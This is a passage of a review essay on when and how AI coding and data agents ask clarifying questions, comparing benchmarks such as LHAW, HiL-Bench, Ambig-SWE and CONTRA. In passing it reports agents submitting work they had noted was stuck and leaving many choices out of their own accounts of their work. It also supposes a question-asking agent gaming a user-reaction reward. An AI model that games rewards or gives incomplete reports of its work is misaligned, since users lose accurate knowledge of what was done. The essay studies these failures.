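Zhou and colleagues prepared 37 test cases based on real websites. For each one, language models wrote a target document to stand for the user's intent, and broke it down into a list of separate requirements $r_1, \dots, r_m$. The alignment score of the agent's document $D$ is the average

$$A(D) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i(D)$$

where a language model acting as judge gives each requirement 1 if the document covers it, 0 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the description is too thin. An average is a forgiving measure. Under the all-or-nothing product that Liu and colleagues use, a document that misses a single requirement would score 0.

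DeepSeek-R1 played the user, instructed to act as an entrepreneur who doesn't understand technical terms. Zhou and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and a Claude model in the role, but neither could convincingly say "don't care" or "don't know". In a check on 272 exchanges, DeepSeek-R1's answers agreed with human annotators' answers 67.7% of the time, not far below the 72.2% agreement among the annotators.

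The comparison covered three ways of producing the document. In the first, a coding tool wrote it from the opening request without asking any questions. In the second, a model first talked freely with the simulated user. In the third, a model used the tree.

| Model | Coding tool, no questions | Free dialogue | Tree | Tree compared with tool | Tree compared with dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
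| GPT-5 | 0.481 (Codex) | 0.503 | 0.670 | +39% | +33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 (Claude Code) | 0.565 | 0.618 | +4% | +9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 (Gemini CLI) | 0.359 | 0.554 | +19% | +54% |

The tree scored highest with all three models. Zhou and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately, using GPT-5. Closed questions without the tree improved the score for core functions by 4.7%. Adding the tree, with the small model o4-mini revising it, raised the improvement to 11.7%. Keeping track of earlier answers and adapting to them therefore seems to matter at least as much as making each question easy.

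They also had Claude Opus 4.5 build complete websites from the documents. According to an AI judge, sites built from documents written without interaction met 0.338 of the requirements, compared with 0.656 for those built from the tree's documents. Human judges, who scored only sites that could be deployed, rated the no-interaction sites higher than the AI judge did, at 0.453, but still preferred the tree's. This is useful evidence because the benefit carried over to the finished sites, even though the agent building them could have ignored the documents. The tree's sites still lacked about a third of what the user wanted.

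A small test with a real person, a non-expert, gave a similar result. The person worked through ten cases with GPT-5, and the scores rose as they completed more leaves. The test had no comparison group, and the researchers supplied the requirements, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would work with someone's own half-formed wishes.

### What the 54% figure compares

The paper's summary reports a 54% improvement, which compares the tree with free dialogue using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lowest score in the table. Free dialogue was a weak baseline for both Gemini and Claude. Gemini scored 0.359 with free dialogue and 0.464 when its coding tool asked no questions, and Claude showed the same pattern with a smaller difference.

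Results were 39% better with GPT-5, 19% better with Gemini and 4% better with Claude after a tree of questions than after simply handing the request to a coding tool. With only 37 cases, the difference for Claude could easily be chance, and Claude Code scored slightly higher on user experience without asking anything (0.511 against 0.500). The coding tools also have their own harnesses and instructions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the questions.

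The overall scores for free dialogue also fit poorly with the scores for the five parts of the document. With GPT-5, the tree leads dialogue by between 0.077 and 0.128 on every part but by 0.167 overall, which is hard to get from any ordinary average. For Gemini, a plain average of the five parts gives 0.403 for dialogue and 0.528 for the tree, so the tree still leads, but its gain is 31% instead of 54%.

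The set-up also favours the tree because its five main branches are the same five headings the judge uses to score the document, so the agent is certain to raise every broad topic that counts. Someone commissioning a customer report has no such outline to give the agent. The simulated user also has the complete target document and answers "don't care" to anything outside it, so the agent learns which features aren't on the scoring list. Real people often don't know their requirements this completely, which is one of several reasons to be careful with results from simulated users. The experiment mainly shows that a tree is good at extracting requirements that somebody already has.

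### Training the agent to ask better questions

Zhou and colleagues also tried to improve the questions by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for good results. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to conduct the conversations. The first reward used nothing but the user's reactions:

$$\text{user reward} = -\frac{\text{number of "don't care" answers}}{\text{number of answers}}$$

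This method doesn't need experts to judge anything, so if it worked well, a product could learn from its ordinary users while they use it. But the average score rose only slightly, from 0.532 to 0.536 in the set-up used for training and from 0.616 to 0.629 when GPT-5 revised the tree and wrote the document. In the training set-up, the scores for non-functional requirements and business rules fell. The training runs also used simulated users, although the paper describes the method as learning from human feedback.

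Adding two expert rewards worked better. One scored the finished document against the target, and the other checked after each leaf whether the new answers had brought the record closer to the target. The averages rose to 0.559 and 0.659. Training covered only two of the five branches, but the other three also improved, and conversations took fewer turns. Both expert rewards require the target document, which is not available in ordinary use.

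The user reward also has a weakness, because an agent can avoid "don't care" answers by keeping to subjects the person has already shown an interest in. The analyst would happily answer ten questions about the ranking, and the agent would earn a perfect reward without asking about the fiscal year. Zhou and colleagues don't report whether this happened, but it would be worth checking before training a product this way.

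### Where decomposition breaks

Some tasks can't be split into parts without losing information. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the wider chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. The model that Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained saw only a short passage and reported a marriage proposal. They also describe a case in which resentment builds through details so small that each chapter's summary leaves them out, a problem that more context at one point wouldn't fix.

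Decisions can interact in the same way. Suppose the analyst agrees on one leaf to rank customers by revenue, and on another to leave out one-off purchases. Both rules are sensible, but together they might remove the company's biggest customer, who bought a single expensive machine, and the analyst would reject that result. The tree in the study passes earlier answers on to later leaves, which should catch some of these conflicts, but it has no step where the person reviews the decisions together.

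Checking the parts separately can also make a person too confident in the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in AI systems that do safety research. Each finding may be sound as far as it goes, but the findings share assumptions, data and models, so their errors tend to occur together. The paper argues that existing oversight methods based on decomposition don't handle this well. The same problem can arise in a customer report, though the stakes are much lower. Suppose three sections of a report each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, all three sections will be wrong in one report in 1,000. If the only possible error is in a table that all three sections rely on, they will all be wrong in one report in 10. In either case, a reader who checks each section and finds that they agree will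 take the agreement as confirmation.

A tree can also leave out an important question. One case with a real user concerned a tool for monitoring how fast websites load. The printed exchange covers how sensitive the alerts should be, what counts as slow and which regions to include. The target also included a command-line tool and a way for other programs to connect, but the finished document had neither. Closed questions make this kind of omission harder to notice, because a person choosing between three options is less likely to think of a fourth. Zhou and colleagues instruct their agent to check occasionally whether its questions cover what the user cares about, but this helps only if the user can name what is missing.

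Answering questions also takes the person's time. Zhou and colleagues write that the tree can grow indefinitely as long as the user can keep up, but they count turns of conversation, not minutes or effort. A modest tree with 15 leaves and three questions per leaf takes 15 minutes at 20 seconds a question. That is worthwhile for a website that will take weeks to build, but not for a report that the analyst could correct in five minutes. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) points out that oversight tools generally assume users have the time and motivation to inspect things carefully. In the website-monitoring case, the agent offered a recommended option for each question, and the user answered "recommended" to two questions out of three. Those answers are quick, but they record the agent's guess as the user's preference.

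The hardest case is a person who finds out what they want only by seeing a result. The analyst may choose revenue, then look at the finished list and realise that the board will ask about profit. Asking more questions beforehand may not reveal this. The tree handles this case badly because its instructions forbid changes to completed leaves. If the person could edit the whole plan, they could at least go back. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that the system may build on an early misunderstanding and commit to the wrong goal.

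For some tasks, a quick partial result would help more than another question. The agent could rank by revenue, by orders and by profit, and show the analyst the top ten names under each before writing anything. This takes three short queries, and an analyst who knows the customers might spot the wrong list at once.

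## Clarifying questions: whether to ask and what to ask

On a small job like the customer report, there is time for only a few questions, so the agent has to decide whether a gap is worth asking about and, if so, which question will fill it.

### When a question is worth the interruption

When doing nothing is not an option, Horvitz's choice between acting and asking comes down to a comparison of losses. Let $p$ now be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, and $L$ the loss if it is. Let $R$ be the expected loss that remains after the person answers, and $c$ the cost of interrupting them. The agent should ask when

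$$pL - R > c$$

The left side is the value of information, meaning the loss that the agent can expect an answer to prevent.

In an invented example, fixing a report ranked by the wrong measure takes 60 minutes, and answering a question takes the analyst 5 minutes, including the time to get back to other work. If the agent's guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, guessing leads to an average of 18 minutes of fixing. A clear answer avoids all of it, so the agent should ask. If the chance is only 5%, the average is 3 minutes and the agent should guess. The break-even point is a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%.

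The ranking may still be wrong after the analyst replies, perhaps because they skimmed the question. If the chance of that is 5%, $R$ is 3 minutes and the question is worth 15 minutes instead of 18. The rule also shows which questions to drop. The agent may well guess wrong about bars or lines, but switching takes a minute, so asking would take 5 minutes to save at most one.

Pu and colleagues state the same rule in words and list three drawbacks of asking: it interrupts the person, delays the run, and reduces the person's trust if the agent asks too many questions.

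An analyst could roughly estimate $L$ and $c$, but the agent has to estimate $p$ itself, and that estimate is the weak point. An agent that puts $p$ at 5% when it is really 30% will guess instead of asking, and lose 13 minutes on average as a result.

One remedy is to have the agent rate its uncertainty about the request before it acts, as in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026). A rating of 0 means that the goal fixes every detail, and 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference they didn't state. The agent must ask if its rating is at or above a set threshold. It rates its confidence in the action separately. This matters because the agent can be certain that a query ranks customers correctly by orders and still not know whether the analyst wanted them ranked that way. Suri, Mathur and colleagues make the same distinction in *Structured Uncertainty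 guided Clarification for LLM Agents*. They look for gaps in the arguments that the agent's tools require, such as a "sort by" field that could take revenue or orders, and choose questions by their expected value.

A self-rating is still the model's own opinion, so researchers have looked for ways to check it from outside.

### Removing information on purpose

LHAW, a benchmark by Pu and colleagues, estimates how much a missing detail matters by having agents try the task without it. It starts with fully specified tasks and works in three steps.

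1. A language model marks pieces of information in the task. It scores each one for how much damage a wrong value would do (criticality) and how easily an agent could work out the right one (guessability), and ranks them by criticality × (1 − guessability).
2. The model removes one or two pieces, either by deleting them or by putting vaguer words in their place.
3. Agents attempt the incomplete task several times, and the results determine its class.

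A task is *outcome-critical* if every attempt fails, *divergent* if some attempts succeed but they end in different states, and *benign* if every attempt reaches the same successful result, which means agents can fill the gap themselves. Sometimes a deletion creates a different task rather than an unclear one. For example, "Find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", which is clear. A language model filters out such cases.

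The repeated attempts measure $p$ in the decision rule. $p$ is close to 1 for outcome-critical tasks and close to 0 for benign ones, regardless of what the agent believes.

The final set has 285 variants: 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. They come from MCP-Atlas (use of many software tools), TheAgentCompany (a simulated office) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repairs). Pu and colleagues ran each variant with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table gives the MCP-Atlas results as pass@3, the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeds.

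| Model | Complete task | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Points gained per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 15 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked about 480 questions over 300 runs and Sonnet asked 186. But a high gain per question isn't always a good sign. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question of any model (24 points per 100 questions) because it asked in only 18% of runs, but its success rate rose by just 4.8 points.

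Whether to ask another question depends on how much the answer would help, and one experiment comes close to measuring that. Pu and colleagues varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about how busy its user was, and scored the share of each task's checkpoints that it reached. When told that the user was very busy, the model asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. When told nothing about this, it asked 186 and gained 23.3, and when told that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The first 62 extra questions therefore added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3. The model did adjust how much it asked when it was told how busy the user was.

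Questions helped less on the other two benchmarks. Averaged across models, they raised success from 30% to 37% on the office tasks and from 73% to 79% on the code repairs. On the code repairs, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points. Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in 11% of runs and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

The agents' instructions warned that the task might be missing critical information. Agents in ordinary use don't get this hint, so they may ask less often. Pu and colleagues also selected MCP-Atlas tasks that three of the models had already solved at least once in three attempts. Those models would probably fall a little short of 100% if they tried these tasks again, even with complete instructions, so the answers may have recovered more of the loss than the table suggests.

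### Why a vague phrase can be worse than a gap

Pu and colleagues also compared ways of removing information from 233 candidate tasks, using Gemini 3 Flash. When they deleted details, the model succeeded on 29.6% of the tasks, and 146 tasks were outcome-critical. When they replaced the same details with vague words, the model succeeded on only 19.2%, and 173 were outcome-critical.

In one task, the original instruction gives the exact colour code for a spreadsheet's header cells. The deleted version says only to change the background colour, and the vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue". Pu and colleagues suggest that vague phrases like this lead agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while a missing detail is easier to notice and ask about. Their comparison counted failures, not questions, so it doesn't test this explanation directly. If the explanation is right, it is a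 problem for ordinary requests, because people often write phrases like "top customers" or "the usual format" and rarely omit a detail entirely.

### Noticing that something is missing

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents notice gaps as they work. They added three to five "blockers" to each of 150 database queries and 150 code repairs, for a total of 1,131 blockers. Of these, 42% were missing values, such as the time limit in a request to count "quick pit stops". Another 36% were ambiguous, and 22% were contradictory, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that named southern ones. They made sure that agents couldn't guess or look up the answers.

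They score the questions on two quantities:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{questions that hit a blocker}}{\text{questions asked}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{blockers resolved}}{\text{all blockers}}$$

An agent that asks too little has low recall, and one that asks about everything has low precision.

| Task and model | Pass@3, complete | Pass@3, must ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
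| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Code: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| Code: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Code: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Code: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

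The GPT models asked too few questions on both database and code tasks. Gemini found many of the database blockers, but its questions were broad and often irrelevant. Claude best balanced finding blockers with asking relevant questions on database tasks, but its questions were the least precise on code tasks, where only about a quarter addressed a blocker. Trinh and colleagues think models tend to guess on code tasks because they have learned so many common ways of doing things.

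The scoring exaggerates the collapse in success, because an agent that asks about most of the blockers still fails the task if it misses one. If Claude found each database blocker independently 61% of the time, it would find all four in a typical task on only 14% of attempts. At least one of three attempts would then succeed about 36% of the time, which is close to the measured 39.3%.

Agents don't always ask a question when they notice a problem. In 45% of the cases where Claude failed because its work was poorly aligned with the user's request, it had written in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted the work anyway.

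Trinh and colleagues score agents by the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so that an agent can't get a high score by flooding the user with questions. An agent that resolves four of five blockers with 50 questions scores only 14.5%. Whether that is too harsh depends on how long mistakes take to fix. With the customer report's numbers, the analyst would spend 250 minutes answering 50 questions to prevent at most 240 minutes of rework, so the low score is fair. If each mistake took a working day to fix, answering the same 50 questions would save far more time than it took.

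Every task in *HiL-Bench* has gaps, so the benchmark can't show whether agents refrain from asking questions when a request is complete. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) included both complete and incomplete requests. It used GPT-4o to shorten 500 bug reports that human annotators had judged complete into brief summaries. Agents then received either the full report or the summary at random, with a prompt that encouraged questions mildly or strongly.

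| Model | Mild: asked needlessly | Mild: failed to ask | Strong: asked needlessly | Strong: failed to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The summaries looked very different from the full reports, so telling them apart should have been easy, but only the two Sonnet models did it well, and each did best with a different prompt. Stronger encouragement to ask made Llama ask about nearly everything, had no effect on Qwen, and made DeepSeek ask less. The prompt mostly changed how often a model asked and did little to help it recognise incomplete requests. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which asked fewer unnecessary questions and also missed fewer incomplete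 requests. These models are old and newer ones should do better, but a developer who adds a line to the prompt to encourage questions needs to test it on complete requests too.

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required models to ask questions, the answers helped every model. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on complete reports, and Llama reached 54% of its own. The Claude Sonnet models did well partly because they explored the code first and asked only for what they couldn't find there. Since a person's time is usually more valuable than an agent's, an agent should search first whenever the answer might be in the files.

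Another approach is to have a separate agent look for missing information. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) paired a coding agent with one that does only this. On incomplete versions of the same kind of bug report, the pair solved 69.4% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The pair asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. An agent that is busy writing code may carry on despite a gap that a separate agent would be more likely to notice.

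### Which question to ask

Models are better at asking clarifying questions than at deciding whether to ask them. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eleven coding agents on 2,250 short programming tasks that had a missing goal, missing technical conditions or an ambiguous term, and scored the agents' questions. Over a conversation, GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing conditions and took an average of 1.5 turns to clear up each one. The slowest agent, Qwen2.5-Coder, took 2.4.

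Results are much worse when a model can skip the question and write code. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming problems and wrote down the question that would recover each detail. At every turn, the model had to either ask one question or submit its program. The problems were missing 1.6 details on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked only 0.29 questions per problem and GPT-5 asked 0.70. When one detail was missing, the best model asked the right question 30% of the time. When two were missing, no model asked about both more than 8% of the time. Letting Sonnet 4.5 reason for longer before replying didn't improve its questions.

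Whether the models asked depended heavily on what was missing. Three of the five models tested without extended reasoning always asked about missing numerical precision, such as the number of decimal places. But none asked more than 12.5% of the time about a missing comparison rule, meaning what to sort by or how to break ties. "Top customers" lacks such a rule, but this is harder to notice than a missing unit because the phrase reads like a complete instruction.

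### Testing a question by running both answers

A model can check whether a clarifying question matters by writing the program for each possible answer and comparing the results. The idea goes back to ClarifyGPT (2024). There, a model writes several programs from the same request and runs them on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the model may have read the request in more than one way, and it asks the user about the difference.

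This method has two weaknesses. Outputs also differ when one of the programs has a bug, which leads to pointless questions. And the programs may all agree because the model makes the same assumption every time, a risk that *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) examines. For example, if the analyst meant revenue but all ten programs rank customers by orders, comparing their outputs won't reveal the mistake.

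Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, start from the questions instead of the programs:

1. The model lists possible questions, each with two plausible answers. It keeps going until two rounds in a row add nothing new, or it reaches a limit.
2. It drops questions that have no bearing on what the program should do, and questions that the request already answers. In the second case, it must cite the text that contains the answer.
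3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs agree on it, which filters out most bugs. The question survives if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input.
4. The model asks one of the surviving questions, then uses the reply to choose the next one or to stop. It can ask five at most.

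The third step is a rough test for the value of information, because a wrong guess does no harm if both answers give the same result. It doesn't measure how much a difference matters, so a question about how to break ties passes as easily as one about whether to rank by revenue or orders. An agent working on the customer report could run a better test because it has the real data. It could rank last quarter's customers by revenue and by orders, and skip the question if the two lists match.

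Fang and colleagues compared four methods on *ClarifyCodeBench*. The figures are averages over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Method | Missing details asked about | Questions that hit a missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt the model to ask or write code | 19.3% | 41.6% |
| Ask or Assume (separate agent) | 23.6% | 33.0% |
| ClarifyGPT | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| CONTRA | 38.0% | 45.4% |

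CONTRA did best on both measures, although it still missed most of the missing details. Choosing each question in light of earlier answers made a bigger difference than running the programs. Without running them, GPT-5-mini found slightly more of the missing details (38.9% compared with 34.6%), but the share of its questions that found one fell from 36.2% to 28.0%.

CONTRA was also fairly good at not asking questions when a request was already complete. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, it asked needless questions on 5% of 80 complete tasks, the same rate as Claude Code, while OpenHands did so on 32.5%. CONTRA asked for 20.7% of the missing details, compared with 6.3% and 8.4% for the two products.

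However, better questions hardly improved the programs. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA asked about 37% of the missing details, compared with 15% for plain prompting, but the share of correct programs rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. One likely reason is that the models can often guess the deleted detail, especially since the problems are public and may have been in their training data. If so, many questions about deleted details had little value under the decision rule, because $p$ was low. Questions may help more on larger, more open-ended jobs. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) found that clarifying the requirements in conversation improved the code on all three of its benchmarks, which cover games, small apps and websites.

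Fang and colleagues also built CONTRA into a plugin for Claude Code that lets the agent finish without asking questions, then lists the choices that the request left open, with an alternative for each. On 40 small tasks it listed 262 decisions, 116 of which the agent had left out of its own account of its work. Listing the choices makes $L$ much smaller for a guess that the person can see and reverse at once. But the person has to read the list, and after a long run an early choice may no longer be easy to change.

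### The user who always answers

In all of these experiments, a language model or a script plays the user. In LHAW, GPT-4.1 has the complete task and a list of the removed details. In *Ambig-SWE*, GPT-4o has the full bug report and the names of the files that need changing, which the person who reported the bug often wouldn't know. In *HiL-Bench*, a model either gives the exact answer or replies "irrelevant question". These simulated users reply at once, have the answer to any question on their list, and never get annoyed.

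That sets both $R$ and $c$ close to zero in the decision rule, which makes asking look better than it is. Suppose the analyst can answer only one time in four, for instance because they have never heard of the two revenue tables. A question that would otherwise save 18 minutes then saves 4.5 on average, less than the 5 minutes it takes. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per task and Claude Sonnet 4 asked four. The difference didn't affect the simulated user, but it might bother a developer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real ones.

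The simulations can also make asking look less useful than it would be with real people. A colleague who heard a slightly misdirected question about the pit stops would probably work out what the agent needed and explain it, whereas the simulated user in *HiL-Bench* would dismiss the question.

In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tried to imitate particular users, using recordings of 89 real coding sessions. For each session, language models work out what the user wanted, what they accepted or rejected, and what prompted each request. For example, a user might ask for a new test only after seeing a feature work. The simulated user then uses this information to respond to a new agent in the original user's writing style.

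An AI judge compared the simulated replies with the real users' replies and gave them 53 out of 100. When the simulator wrote three replies in a row, the score fell to 45. A simpler simulator, which knew the user's goals and criteria but not what had prompted each request, scored 26 and 25 on the same two tests. In 78% of the simpler simulator's replays, it asked for something earlier than the real user had. Real people tend to bring up requirements as the work reminds them, so a simulated user that starts with a list of requirements makes the agent's job easier.

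Kim and colleagues also tested whether the simulated users' responses reflected the real users' preferences. They ran one agent that repeated actions the real user had objected to and another that avoided them. With SWE-WhatIf's users, the agent that avoided them did better in 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half. With the three other simulators, it did better in 51% to 56%, which could be due to chance. In a separate study, 16 people read replays of their own sessions and marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Three said the simulated version kept insisting on something they would have let go.

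Even these users are unusually attentive, since they read every tool call and its result. They also ask only for what the real person asked for in the recording, even if a new agent's work would have given that person a new idea.

How users reveal what they want can also change which model ranks highest. Kim and colleagues replayed 58 of the sessions with five models. GPT-6 Sol ranked first on the 35 tasks where no requests depended on events during the work, and fourth on the 23 where some did. Each model attempted each task only once, so the exact order is uncertain. But an analyst who thinks of profit only after seeing the revenue ranking could easily choose the wrong agent by relying on a benchmark whose users know everything they want from the start.

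## When to ask during a run, and how models are trained to ask

An agent that has decided to ask about "top" still has to choose when. If it asks before opening the database, it may trouble the analyst with a question it could have resolved from the data, but if it waits until half the report is written, the answer may make it start over.

### What an answer is worth later in the run

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the effect of timing using 84 of the incomplete tasks from LHAW. They switched off the agent's tool for asking questions and instead supplied the missing fact at a set point in the run, in a user message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

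The message arrived at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the run, where 100% is the number of actions the same model needed with complete instructions. In two comparison conditions, agents either had complete instructions from the start or never received the missing fact. Up to four models attempted each task three times per condition, for a total of 6,048 runs.

Gulati and colleagues expected the value of an answer to fall as the agent commits itself:

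$$\text{VOI}(t) \le \text{VOI}(0)\,(1 - C(t))$$

VOI is the value of information, $t$ is the point in the run, and $C(t)$ is the share of the work already committed, meaning work that depends on the missing fact. The original definition measures this as a share of the actions taken so far. If every action depended on the missing fact, $C$ would equal 1 from the first action, and any later answer would have no value. The example below therefore uses the share of the whole run.

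In the customer report, a clear answer about "top" saved 18 minutes of repairs and took the analyst 5 minutes to give. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the report takes 20 steps. The first four, which include listing the tables and checking the dates, are the same whichever ranking is used, but every later step depends on the ranking.

| The agent asks after | Committed share $C$ | The answer is worth at most |
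|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | 0% | 18 minutes |
| Step 12 | 40% | 10.8 minutes |
| Step 19 | 75% | 4.5 minutes |

By step 19 the question is no longer worth 5 minutes of the analyst's time. A question about whether to use bars or lines has little value, but it keeps all of that value for much longer because nothing depends on the answer until the agent draws the charts. The formula also counts committed work as lost, which is right for an email the agent has already sent. But an agent can rerun a query in seconds, so a late answer about a draft may be worth more than the formula implies.

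Gulati and colleagues predicted that an agent missing its goal would commit to a course early, since the goal shapes every later step, and that an agent missing inputs would commit more gradually. The table shows pass@3 for the tasks with the clearest results.

| Missing information | Complete task | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
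| Tool use: input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Code repair: goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Code repair: constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| Code repair: input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through the run raised the agent's success rate from 40% to 78%. Most of that gain was lost if the agent learned the goal at 30%, and all of it was lost at 70%. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first or second action.

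In one of these tasks, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, but without further guidance all three models described chose JSON, which is meant for programs. When the request for CSV came halfway through, two of the three had to discard three to five actions. When it came at the 90% point, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

Supplying input information 10% of the way through the run added 13 points, but supplying it at 30% or 50% added only 3, which is about one success among the 28 combinations of model and task. The paper's conclusion that input information stays useful until about halfway is therefore stronger than these figures support. The decline looks gentler than for goal information mainly because there was less to gain.

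### Can a late answer be worse than none?

The code-repair results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that supplying any kind of information past the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never supplying it. Agents that learned a constraint 90% of the way through a run still succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% without it, and late goals and inputs helped too. According to the body of the paper, success with constraint information stayed above the baseline at every point. On the tool-use tasks, supplying inputs at 90% gave a score 8 points below the baseline, but that is a difference of about two successes.

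The code repair results may overstate how well late answers work. Some repairs took only one action when the instructions were complete, so all five messages arrived at that first action, and Gulati and colleagues kept these tasks in the averages. Revising a patch may also be easier for an agent than redoing a chain of tool calls, though the study didn't test this.

All of these samples are small. The goal results for tool use come from 18 combinations of model and task, so one more success raises a success rate by almost 6 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, the benefit was statistically significant only in the first 30% of the run, and only for goals and constraints whose absence had made agents fail. The simulated office tasks add little evidence, because agents completed at most 29% of them even with full instructions.

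Gulati and colleagues also measured what share of the agent's actions before each message were ones that an agent with the complete task did not take. On the office tasks, this share rose from 0% for messages at 10% of the run to 21.7% for messages at 90%. Some of those actions were useful exploration, such as looking through a database for the right table, so the figure is an upper limit on wasted work. Still, it shows that late answers can waste time and money even when the agent starts over and succeeds, which success rates don't measure.

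### When agents choose the moment themselves

In a second experiment, three models could ask a simulated user questions at any time. Each model ran 100 sessions on seven office tasks, with instructions that warned of missing information.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of first question | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run | 11% |
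| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | None asked | Not reported |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that no current model asks within the best window. The first questions look late for settling a goal, but the best window for goals comes mostly from the tool-use tasks. These sessions used office tasks, where supplying the goal made no reliable difference at any point. Some delay is also sensible when the agent has to look at the data before it knows what to ask. The models are several versions behind the newest ones, so the sessions are more useful for learning how to measure timing than for judging how today's agents behave.

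Claude completed more tasks than GPT-5.2 with about a quarter as many questions. Claude asked broader questions, such as what format the user wanted, while GPT-5.2 asked about specifics, such as whether quarters were fiscal or calendar. The models differ in many other ways, so their questions may not explain why Claude completed more tasks.

### The best moment for the person

A good time for an agent to ask a question can be a bad time to interrupt the person. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey had 16 people edit documents, summarise videos and search the web, and interrupted them with a full-screen question about a news story. Beforehand, 25 other people had watched recordings of the tasks and marked the boundaries between steps.

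Participants felt less annoyed, frustrated and rushed when the question came at one of these breaks than in the middle of a step. They also rated the program as more respectful of their work. The timing had no measurable effect on how long the tasks took, although the program recorded times only to the second and could have missed small delays.

Interruptions can make people more stressed even when they finish their work faster. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people answer emails while a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them every two minutes. Not counting the time spent on interruptions, participants finished in about 20.5 minutes, compared with 22.8 when nobody interrupted them, and made no more errors. But they wrote slightly shorter emails, and their average stress rating rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale. Questions related to the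 emails were about as stressful as unrelated ones.

An ask-or-guess rule based only on minutes therefore leaves out part of the burden of an interruption. The second experiment also gives some reason to doubt that a question is only a small burden just because it concerns a report the analyst commissioned. Neither experiment involved AI agents, and both interrupted participants far more often than a typical run would.

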